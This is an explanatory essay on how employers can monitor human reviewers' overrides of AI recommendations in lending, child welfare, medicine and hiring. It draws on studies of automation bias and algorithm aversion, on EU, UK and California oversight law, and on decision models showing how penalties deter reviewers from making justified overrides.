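# Overriding AI recommendations at work: how to monitor disagreement without punishing it

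## What an override is and why reviewers need the power to make one

Hospitals, insurers, courts, child welfare agencies, recruiters and lenders make some decisions by having an AI system recommend an action and a person decide what to do. The person can usually depart from the recommendation, and employers have good reason to track how often that happens and how well it turns out. But monitoring disagreement can lead to punishing it, and people who expect to be punished for disagreeing tend to disagree less. To monitor overrides without punishing them, employers first need to understand what an override is and when it improves a decision.

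The work has five steps. A case arrives, such as an application for a car loan. A model produces a recommendation, which may be a decision, a score or a proposed action. In this example, the recommendation is to refuse the loan because the credit file shows two large debts. A loan officer, the reviewer, looks at the recommendation and the rest of the file. She then makes the final decision. The outcome comes months or years later, when the borrower repays or defaults. If the officer refuses the loan, nobody learns whether the borrower would have repaid, which makes her decision hard to score later.

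An override is a final decision that differs from the recommendation, so the officer overrides if she approves this loan. Agreement is a final decision that follows the recommendation, whether the officer spent twenty minutes on the file or clicked "accept" without opening it.

### When an override makes the decision better

The loan officer might have information that the model never received, such as a letter confirming that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month. Or the officer might see an error in the case, such as the model treating one debt as the two debts because it was listed twice after one lender bought another.

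Child welfare caseworkers often have information that a risk score leaves out. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of meetings at which caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. Some of the teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from 460 items of historical data. The calculation left out the new report, which the caseworkers had read. They also had a view on how far to trust the person who made the report, and they often knew whether the family already had a social worker. They closed one report with a score of 19 because the worrying entries in the historical data were old and the agency had already looked into them.

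The same caseworkers were sometimes wrong about what information the model lacked. Some expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model did not use parents' criminal records. A reviewer can also count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a mathematical description of a person who treats a recommendation as independent of her own information when both rest on shared evidence, such as a doctor who adjusts a recommendation for a test result it already reflects.

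Suppose a decision has two options and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Let *p* be the probability that the recommendation is wrong, given everything the reviewer can see. Following the recommendation leads to an error with probability *p*, and overriding it leads to an error with probability 1 − *p*. An override helps on average only if *p* is above one half, so extra information justifies an override only if it shows that the recommendation is more likely wrong than right.

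That bar is higher than it sounds when the model is usually right. Suppose the loan model is right 900 times in 1,000, and a debt listed twice turns up in 30 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 9 of the 900 right ones. When an officer sees a duplicate debt, the recommendation is wrong 30 times out of 39, about 77 percent, so she should override. Now suppose she has only a feeling of unease, which occurs in 30 of the 100 wrong cases and 90 of the 900 right ones. Her unease is informative, since it is three times as common when the model is wrong, but if she overrides whenever she feels it, she will be wrong three times in four.

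The threshold for overriding changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. If missing a child in danger is four times as bad as an unnecessary home visit, a caseworker should override a recommendation to investigate only when *p* is above 80 percent, but should override a recommendation to do nothing when *p* is above 20 percent. A penalty that falls on the reviewer personally also shifts her threshold, whatever is at stake for the child.

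### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Reviewers override too rarely in some cases and too often in others. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a reviewer to let a recommendation stand when the evidence in front of her should have made her doubt it. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation.

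Dratsch and colleagues tested this in an experiment described in the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the numbers do not transfer directly to a working clinic, but the drop among experts is hard to dismiss. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength and persistence of the effect seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

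Help from an AI can also fail where human judgement matters most. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 low-confidence items. Showing people the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy well above the baseline on the 46 items the AI got right, but brought no meaningful gain on the 76 it got wrong.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the paper's first study, 361 people played an admissions officer and forecast how well real business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus. The model forecast more accurately, but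 people who had watched it, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat a human. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to a driver who forgives her own bad choice of route but stops trusting a GPS that makes the same mistake.

### What call workers did when the scores were wrong

Laboratory tasks don't show what trained staff do when a real tool fails on real cases. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova a rare chance to study this in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

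The call workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a report, which sends a social worker to the family, or to screen it out. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The version in the study used two models, one to estimate the chance that a child would be placed outside the home and the other to estimate the chance that the child would be reported again. The tool turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the highest score that any child in the report received from either model. If any child's placement score reached 18, the tool also showed a "mandatory screen-in" flag, but a worker could still screen the report out with a supervisor's approval.

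The fault was in the live database queries, some of which returned zeros instead of real counts and indicators, so the tool calculated scores from bad inputs. The researchers later recalculated each score from the proper records and compared it with the score the worker had seen. Some of the mismatch arose because the records of who is who in a family change as a case develops. Most displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones, but some were far enough off to add a wrong flag or remove a correct one. The researchers excluded calls that the law requires the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, because workers have no choice in those cases. This left 11,802 reports.

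The workers had been paying attention to the tool. After it was introduced, they chose different families to screen in, though they still screened in about 45 percent of reports, probably because the county investigates as many families as it has staff for. Among reports whose correct score called for a flag, the share they screened in rose from 58 to 71 percent.

Overrides are easiest to count among flagged reports. Workers screened in 66 percent of all flagged reports and overrode the flag on the other 34 percent. When a report was flagged only because of the wrong score, they overrode the flag more often, in 43 percent of cases, even though every override needed a supervisor's approval. They still followed the wrong flag in the other 57 percent.

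A displayed score of 12 doesn't recommend a yes or no that workers could override, so the researchers used a different test for the rest of the scale. If workers followed the score blindly, they would screen in the same share of reports at a given displayed score whether or not that score was correct. But they screened in a larger share when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30 percent of the others. The investigations supported these decisions, as more than half of the underestimated families in that range went on to receive services after screen-in, compared with 15 percent of the rest. When the score was too high, there was no such clear pattern except at the very top of the scale.

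De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to other information was a large part of the explanation. The workers heard the call themselves and could open the county's records, which still held the right figures when the tool was reading zeros. Many of them had also learned to screen calls before scores were introduced. It is unclear whether staff who start after the tool arrives would do as well, and a study of past decisions cannot show this.

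The fault also did not affect reports at random. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) re-analysed the data and found that the features of a case partly predicted the error in its score. Reports with wrong scores may therefore have differed from other reports in ways that workers would have reacted to even if the scores had been correct. The data could also look much the same whether a worker noticed that a score was wrong or gave it little weight and relied on the call.

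The evidence on wrong flags is thin. The re-analysis, with a somewhat different sample, contained only 41 of them, and if the earlier sample held about as many, the gap between 57 and 66 percent could easily be chance. Fogliato and colleagues also found that workers screened in wrongly flagged reports at a higher rate than reports that rightly had no flag, and that those investigations seemed less likely to lead to anything further. They read this as a hint of automation bias, but the numbers were too small to say more. Both results can be true, since a wrong flag may make workers more likely to investigate, but less so than a right one. The evidence on scores that were too low is much firmer. After allowing for the month, the worker and the type of allegation, the odds that a worker screened in an underestimated report were about 1.7 times those for a report with the same correct score and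 no error.

In this study, a "wrong" score also means only one that differs from what the tool should have displayed. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child, and outcomes are visible only for the families that workers chose to investigate. The county replaced the first version of the tool in December 2018, and later versions dropped the prediction of further reports because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect, as the county's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) explains.

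### Overrides can also make decisions worse

The Allegheny data cannot show whether the workers' discretion beat the tool overall. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a randomised trial of a similar tool in another county. Children's hospital visits for injuries were 29 percent lower when teams could consult the score and were free to disregard it than when teams had no score. Workers with the tool did at least as well as the estimated best the score could have done alone, though that estimate is imprecise. A rule requiring an investigation above some score would probably not have helped, because the workers were already identifying high-scoring children who later came to little harm.

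In other settings, overrides do more harm than good. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. In 21 percent of all cases the AI was right and the person's first judgement was wrong, and people switched to its answer in only 34 percent of those. In another 13 percent the AI was wrong and the person was right, and people kept their answer in 80 percent of those. That works out to roughly 14 harmful overrides and 10 helpful ones in every 100 cases. If people had always accepted the AI's answer in those 34 disputed cases, they would have got 21 right. With their overrides they got 17 or 18. These are averages over very different tasks, so they are a poor guide to any one workplace, but they show that a sincere disagreement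 with a good model is more often mistaken than not. Most of the bail judges whom economists have studied also did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

An employer therefore needs to ask separately whether reviewers have the power to override and whether they use it well. Doctors at a hospital may have complete freedom to override recommendations and use that freedom badly. Reviewers with excellent judgement may work for an insurer that gives them only four minutes per file and no "disagree" button.

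## What makes the power to override real

To override a recommendation, reviewers need the authority to decide differently, enough time to examine the case, some information the model lacks, and a way to enter a different decision. Their organisation must then carry that decision out. If any of these is missing, a reviewer may accept a recommendation she would otherwise have rejected, so her agreement is weak evidence that the model was right.

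Sterz and colleagues hold that a person overseeing an AI needs four things: the means to intervene, the knowledge to see when she should, control over her own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) adopt this list in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. Employers affect all four. A reviewer at the end of a ten-hour shift has less control over her attention, and one who expects trouble for disagreeing has less motivation to look for errors.

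### How each condition can fail

Formal authority is the easiest condition to check, because it usually depends on a written rule. But the rule may give the reviewer less authority than it seems to. If a claims reviewer must pass every disagreement to a manager, the manager holds the power to override and the reviewer can only make suggestions. The hotline workers in Allegheny County were in between, since they could screen out a flagged report only with a supervisor's approval. Managers can also grant the authority on paper but discourage its use, for example by setting an adherence target, which specifies how closely decisions must match the recommendations.

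Time is easier to take away without anyone noticing. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check the marks an AI had given to 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline answers. The researchers chose the time limit, so it doesn't show how much time employers allow, but the same calculation applies to any job. If a file takes ten minutes to read and a reviewer has four minutes for each, she can read two of every five files and has to skim or accept the rest.

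The reviewer also needs information that the model lacks, such as what the Allegheny workers learned from the calls. A recruiter who sees only the model's ranking and the CVs it was based on might notice that the model misread a CV, but she cannot know that an applicant has since finished a degree. The reviewer also needs to know what information the model used, which the Douglas County caseworkers were sometimes wrong about.

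Some software has a button for accepting a recommendation but none for rejecting it, so a reviewer who disagrees must leave the case and enter her decision on another screen. The options can also be too narrow. A loan officer who would lend a smaller sum, but can choose only "approve" or "refuse", has to pick a decision she thinks is wrong. If a screen lists 50 recommendations above a single "approve all" button, a reviewer can approve them all without opening one, but has to do extra work to disagree with any of them.

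Finally, the override has to take effect. Suppose the loan officer notices that the credit file lists one debt twice, and approves the loan. If head office then runs a second automated check on the same file, that check may refuse the applicant again for the same reason. The power to override also has little practical value if it comes too late, as when a recruiter can reinstate a rejected applicant only after the interviews are full. Supervisors can still read the file and reverse a bad override, which is ordinary quality control. But if they examine only the overrides, they will miss the wrong recommendations that reviewers accepted.

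### When overriding takes more work than agreeing

Even where all the conditions hold, overriding may take more effort than agreeing. Agreeing often takes one click, while overriding requires a written reason, a supervisor's approval or both. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) lists such requirements among the safeguards that agencies already use but researchers still need to evaluate.

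The extra work of overriding a recommendation matters most when time is short. Suppose a loan officer has four hours to review 60 files. Reading each file takes three and a half minutes and accepting a recommendation takes almost no time, so she has 30 minutes to spare. Each override takes ten more minutes, because she has to write a reason and reach a supervisor, so she has time for three. If the model is wrong in one file in ten, six files need an override, and she can correct only half of them even if she spots them all. To correct the other three, she would have to leave eight or nine files unread.

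Employers have grounds for asking reviewers to explain an override. They learn what the reviewer knew, and having to write the explanation may make a careless reviewer think again, which is useful because sincere disagreement with a good model often turns out to be mistaken. But the requirement slows down good overrides as much as bad ones and does nothing about careless agreement.

An employer can narrow the gap by shortening the form, or by asking for reasons on a random sample of agreements as well. It can also have reviewers record a provisional decision before they see the recommendation, so that they judge the case themselves whether or not they then disagree. Green cites experiments in which this kind of prompt improved how people used algorithmic advice. But the extra step takes time on every case, so an employer who adds it without reducing the caseload may just leave reviewers short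 of time elsewhere.

It is unclear how many overrides the extra work prevents. The Allegheny workers overrode flags even though they needed approval, but nobody knows how many more they would have overridden without that requirement.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have begun to require some of these conditions, mostly the ones that are easiest to write down. The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between the companies that supply "high-risk" systems and the organisations that use them. In the European Commission's text of the Act, *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, stop the system, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular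 situation. *Article 26* requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Together, the two articles cover formal authority, a working control and some of the knowledge a reviewer needs. They don't set a minimum review time or limit how much harder it can be to override than to agree. A reviewer could argue that "support" includes enough time, but the wording does not settle this. The strictest procedural rule in Article 14 applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

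These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets their start date at 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed high-risk uses, which include hiring and credit scoring, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though public authorities must bring theirs into compliance by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender that installs a system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design may therefore never have to meet the oversight rules.

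British law takes a less direct approach, giving people extra protection when a machine alone makes a significant decision about them. Under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of the Data Protection Act that applies to law enforcement, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Parliament added that test in 2025, and it came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Article 22A of the UK's general data protection law covers solely automated decisions by other organisations. An employer therefore avoids the extra duties only if its reviewers have real influence and don't just rubber-stamp the output.

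The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator that interprets these rules, published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation on 31 March 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) reports that the ICO describes the new law as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". For recruiters, the main test is whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The recruiter who can only reinstate people after the interviews are full would fail that test. Employers do not seem to have settled on what the test means in practice, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions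 evidence that they apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

Counting how often reviewers disagree is an unreliable way to apply the test, because careful reviewers of a good model will usually agree with it. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees 90 percent of the time. Green found that the ICO and European regulators had leaned toward this measure in earlier guidance, warning that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An employer could look compliant under this measure just by encouraging reviewers to reject correct recommendations.

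California's new law applies only to health care. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1979 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duty, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), is that hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take "reasonable steps" to preserve a licensed professional's ability to exercise independent judgement when an AI system informs patient care. The duty covers systems that help with diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, but not appointment booking or payment processing. The act also forbids these organisations to let AI perform clinical tasks that require a licence or direct unlicensed staff in performing them. The state's medical boards have jurisdiction over doctors who break the law, and licensing boards can seek an injunction where a violation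 amounts to practising without a licence.

The act sets no minimum review time for "reasonable steps" and has no rule on batch approvals. A hospital could give a doctor one button that accepts 40 recommendations and argue that she remained able to open each one, though a regulator might reject that argument. The act's duty is to preserve a doctor's ability to exercise judgement. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) summarises the provision as a duty to make sure that she exercises that judgement, which would require more of the hospital.

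Another California law, Senate Bill 947, is more specific about what a reviewer must look at. From July 2027, employers may not discipline or dismiss someone based on software output alone. A person must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as a supervisor's review or examples of the employee's work, according to Holland & Knight. This makes it more likely that the reviewer will have information from outside the model. Newsom vetoed a separate bill that would have banned retaliation against health workers for following or rejecting an AI recommendation.

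### Teachers who could change a wrong mark

Lawmakers who require a power to override expect people to use it when the recommendation is wrong. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece under seemingly near-ideal conditions. Each teacher saw one piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10, with a list labelling each of the answer's five parts as correct or incorrect, and then entered the mark she thought the work deserved. Changing the 5 took no more effort than keeping it, and the list made the right mark easy to work out.

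The mark of 5 was always wrong, either too harsh or too lenient. For some teachers four of the five parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8, and for the others only one part was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers also varied at random whether the 5 came from a human colleague or an AI grading system. They measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points off.

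When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.3 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.5. When the mark was too lenient, the averages were 1.9 points for the colleague and 1.8 for the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

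Teachers were well off the fair mark whoever they thought had given the 5, which is a larger failure than the extra deference to a harsh AI that Goulas and colleagues emphasise. They corrected lenient marks less fully than harsh ones, and for lenient marks the AI label made no clear difference. An employer who wants to know whether reviewers will fix wrong recommendations should probably worry more about the influence of any suggested mark than about the extra influence of one from an AI. The experiment cannot measure the influence of seeing a suggested mark directly, because every teacher saw one.

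The reason for the AI effect is also uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to how competent the teachers thought the grader was. But the teachers rated competence after marking the work, and on average they rated the AI below the colleague, which makes it less likely that they deferred to the AI because it seemed competent. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although some of the differences between groups could be due to chance.

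This survey gave each teacher one exercise about an invented case, so no real student would receive the mark. Goulas and colleagues point out that in a real school, ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could lead teachers to rely more on either the AI or their own judgement. Still, these teachers had the authority and information to override the AI, and an easy control for doing so, and many left much of the error in place.

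### Recruiters and bankers who overrode too much

Researchers at the European Commission found nearly the opposite problem in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). They asked 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of job or loan applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a set of sums or played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done many sums or repaid a lot.

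About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used the applicants' gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI, which used neither. The researchers told both AI groups what their AI did, including that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals gave the grades little weight. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they chose that person only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following whichever AI they had. Because they overrode it so often, they earned no more than the people who chose without help.

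Yet the grades changed who got picked. Without an AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. The professionals were free to override the AI and often did, but this did not protect applicants from a biased model. An employer cannot take a high override rate as proof that a model has little influence, because a small influence in the same direction across many decisions can still change the overall result.

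The study's design partly explains why the overrides were so poor. The researchers deliberately gave the professionals and the models the same facts about each applicant, so the professionals had no extra information, such as a letter about a new job or a phone call. The professionals also never found out which choices had been right. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants complained about this lack of feedback and asked for more guidance on when to override. They saw themselves as representatives of their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of what was fair.

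Choosing who is best at adding up is very different from hiring a nurse. The models' accuracy, between 85 and 92 percent, may also be overstated, because the researchers did not check it on a separate set of applicants. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well recruiters choose when they can interview applicants and later see how their hires perform. They are better evidence that an employer gains little by letting reviewers override a model without giving them any information the model lacks.

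### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Green thinks results like these undermine the whole approach. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised that people must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. His first objection is that most research finds people unable to perform the oversight described in these policies. They follow bad recommendations and override good ones, and neither explanations nor training reliably fixes this.

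The second objection is that if oversight does not work but everyone believes that it does, the promise of a human reviewer makes it easier for an agency to adopt a bad system. Green's example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, when they sentence people. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and about due process, but was reassured that judges would use their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this, because there is no point in using the score if it changes no sentences, and the court's doubts still apply if it does.

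Oversight rules can also shift blame from the people who put a system into use to the people who operate it. After facial recognition software wrongly matched a Black man in Detroit and police arrested him, all three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

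Green would therefore make agencies justify a system before they use it. An agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight, and the public would have to review and approve the case. If a model needs many overrides to be safe, Green thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it. If the model leaves out a factor that matters to the decision, the agency should add that factor or stop using the model.

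That last step seems too strict. Some relevant facts, such as the letter about a better-paid job, turn up too late or too rarely for anyone to build them into a model, so a system that is good on most cases can still need a person to deal with them. The evidence has also become more mixed since 2022, and Grimon and Mills's child welfare trial is among the favourable results. Even the Greek teachers, who performed badly, got roughly halfway from the harsh mark to the fair one.

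In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept much of Green's diagnosis and treat it as a problem of job design. They agree that oversight fails easily and may sometimes be impossible, and they warn that a badly designed system gives people the responsibility to prevent harm without the power to do it. They argue that oversight has to be someone's assigned job, with training, time and clear responsibilities, and they would spread the work across several people. In their example from radiology, a doctor corrects the AI's reading of a particular scan, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety officer watches for signs that the model is getting worse, so the doctor is no longer the only protection against a bad model.

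Faas and colleagues add that the job has to keep people interested. Their workshop participants wanted a clear account of their responsibilities, some insight into the AI's strengths and weaknesses, and contact with other overseers. They also wanted to feel that their contribution made a difference, which is hard when the task is checking 82 marks and most of them are fine.

Neither paper shows that reviewers in a well-designed job catch more wrong recommendations than reviewers in a badly designed one. The workshops collected people's views and ideas for better screens, and organisations have yet to test the framework from Gaube and colleagues. Gaube and colleagues do propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. This is close to the evidence Green wants, but he would require it before an agency switches the system on. If his rule applied to an insurer whose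 reviewers have four minutes per file, the insurer would have to show that they can catch wrong refusals in that time, or else give them longer or do without the model.

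## How a penalty changes the decision to override

A reviewer who has the time, information and authority to override may still accept a recommendation she believes is wrong. Suppose the loan officer approves an applicant whom the model would have refused, and the applicant defaults. Her manager asks why she ignored the system, which nobody would have asked if the model had recommended approval. The lender loses the same amount either way, but the officer faces an override penalty, which is any disadvantage from overriding, or from being wrong after overriding, beyond what she would have faced for the same error had she agreed with the model.

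Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess built a mathematical model of how such a penalty changes decisions. They call the reviewer's preferences "recommendation-dependent" because a mistake is worse for her when she made it against the system's advice. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) tests a closely related idea on bail judges' decisions in Kentucky.

### The threshold with and without a penalty

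In the model, the reviewer chooses between a safe action and a risky one. For the loan officer, refusing is safe and approving is risky. Refusing someone who would have repaid costs c_I, and approving someone who defaults costs c_II. Let *q* be the chance that the applicant defaults, given everything the officer knows, including the system's recommendation.

Approving has an expected cost of *q* × c_II, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × c_I. Approving is therefore the better choice when *q* is below

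c_I / (c_I + c_II).

If both mistakes cost 1, she should approve whenever the risk of default is below 0.50.

A recommendation to refuse can change her estimate of *q*, and if the model is good, it should. But a penalty also changes the threshold itself. Suppose the system recommends refusal, and approving a borrower who then defaults costs the officer an extra Δ_II. The expected cost of approving rises to *q* × (c_II + Δ_II), while the cost of refusing stays the same. She now approves only when *q* is below

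c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II).

With both error costs at 1 and Δ_II at 2, the threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.25. Suppose she puts an applicant's risk of default at 35 percent. The lender's expected loss is 0.35 if she approves and 0.65 if she refuses, so she should override. But her own expected cost is 0.35 × 3, or 1.05, if she approves and only 0.65 if she refuses. She therefore follows the recommendation, which adds 0.30 to the lender's expected loss.

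The officer read the file, noticed that the recommendation was probably wrong and accepted it anyway. This is different from automation bias, and training her to spot more of the model's errors would not change her decision.

When the risk of default is between 25 and 50 percent, the loan officer should override, but the penalty deters her. Below 25 percent she still overrides, and above 50 percent she should refuse the loan anyway. A larger penalty widens this range. As it grows without limit, only officers who are certain that the applicant will repay still override, because the penalty applies only if they are wrong.

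In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the reviewer and the machine each have a separate piece of information, and the outcome depends equally on both. If each mistake carries a loss of 1, their set-up implies that the reviewer alone would be wrong in 25 percent of cases, and so would the machine. A reviewer who sees the machine's recommendation and faces no penalty is wrong in 12.5 percent. Setting Δ_II at 2 raises that to about 14 percent. If the penalties for both kinds of override are large enough, she copies every recommendation, so her own information goes unused and she is again wrong in 25 percent of cases. When the machine has much less information than the reviewer, a recommendation she is penalised for overriding can leave her worse off than no recommendation at all.

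Showing a score instead of a recommendation may not avoid the problem. A judge may read a high risk score as advice to detain, and she may expect more trouble if she releases someone scored at 90 percent than someone scored at 55 percent.

Some people treat the recommended action as their starting point and feel any loss from departing from it more strongly than an equal gain. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this has the same effect as a penalty from a manager. If a loss relative to the recommendation feels three times as bad as an equal gain feels good, a reviewer with error costs of 1 behaves as if Δ were 2. Some reviewers may therefore remain reluctant to override even if their employer removes every sanction for it.

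### Costs that fall on every override

The officer incurs the penalty Δ only when an override goes wrong. Other burdens, such as the ten minutes it takes to write a reason and reach a supervisor, apply to good overrides too. McLaughlin and Spiess briefly consider a fixed burden of this kind on its own. The formula below combines the penalty and the fixed burden as an illustration and does not come from their work.

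Suppose either mistake costs the reviewer L, being wrong after an override costs her Δ more, and every override costs her *k*. Let *p* be the chance that the recommendation is wrong. Following it costs her *p* × L on average. Overriding it costs her (1 − *p*) × (L + Δ) + *k*. She overrides only if *p* is above

(L + Δ + *k*) / (2L + Δ).

With L at 1, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Extra cost of a wrong override (Δ) | Cost of every override (*k*) | Reviewer overrides if the chance of a wrong recommendation is above |
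|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 65% |
| 2 | 0 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 82.5% |
| Any amount | 1 or more | Never |

The last row shows how the two costs differ. Once *k* reaches L, the reviewer follows a recommendation she knows is wrong, because correcting it is at least as bad for her as leaving it.

A ten-minute form can be enough to stop a loan officer from overriding the AI, even though a wrong loan decision surely matters more than ten minutes of paperwork. This is because L includes only the harm that falls on the reviewer, which may be very little. If a refused applicant never complains and no one checks the refusal, the officer may suffer nothing except a bad conscience.

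Small losses also matter when a decision is already close. The loan officer who spots a debt listed twice knows that the recommendation is wrong about 77 percent of the time. With Δ at 2, her threshold is 75 percent, so she still overrides. If she also loses 0.1 for each override, the threshold rises to 77.5 percent and she stops overriding. Of the 1,000 files in the earlier example, 39 contain a duplicate debt. Overriding all of those recommendations would leave nine wrong decisions, while accepting them all would leave 30.

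Some evidence of this effect comes from business forecasting, where managers often adjust software-generated sales forecasts. *Managerial advice-taking* (Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, 2024) cites research by Fildes and Goodwin (2007), which found that forecasters made fewer and smaller adjustments when they had to explain them in writing. The time needed to write an explanation may have deterred them, or they may have worried about having a bad one on file. The first deterrent would be the same for every adjustment, and the second would be closer to Δ.

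Examining a case takes effort too, even if the reviewer ends up agreeing. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) models someone who can accept an AI's answer or work out her own. She gains a reward for a correct answer, incurs a penalty for a wrong one, and spends effort only if she does the work. She accepts the AI's answer unless her own accuracy exceeds the AI's by more than the effort divided by the sum of the reward and the penalty. If the effort is 0.2 and the reward and penalty are 1 each, the gap has to exceed ten percentage points. Someone who would be right 85 percent of the time therefore accepts the answer of an AI that is right 76 percent of the time, even if she knows both numbers.

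Reviewers may accept a wrong recommendation because checking it takes effort or because overriding it means filling in a form. Shortening the form would help reviewers who already know the recommendation is wrong, but it would do little for those who don't check and so never find the error. They need more time or a stronger reason to look.

Higher stakes can help both, provided they apply to every decision. In Holstein and colleagues' model, larger rewards and penalties for accuracy make the effort matter less. In the formula above, raising L while Δ and *k* stay fixed moves the threshold back towards 50 percent. But an employer who raises the stakes only for reviewers who disagree raises Δ instead, which moves the threshold away from 50 percent.

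### Why overrides towards the risky option cost more

Suppose the officer approves a loan against the AI's advice and the borrower defaults. The lender then has a record of both the default and the recommendation to refuse. Wrongly refusing a loan leaves no such record. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the same imbalance in bail decisions, where a judge's mistake becomes visible only if she releases someone who then misses court or commits a crime.

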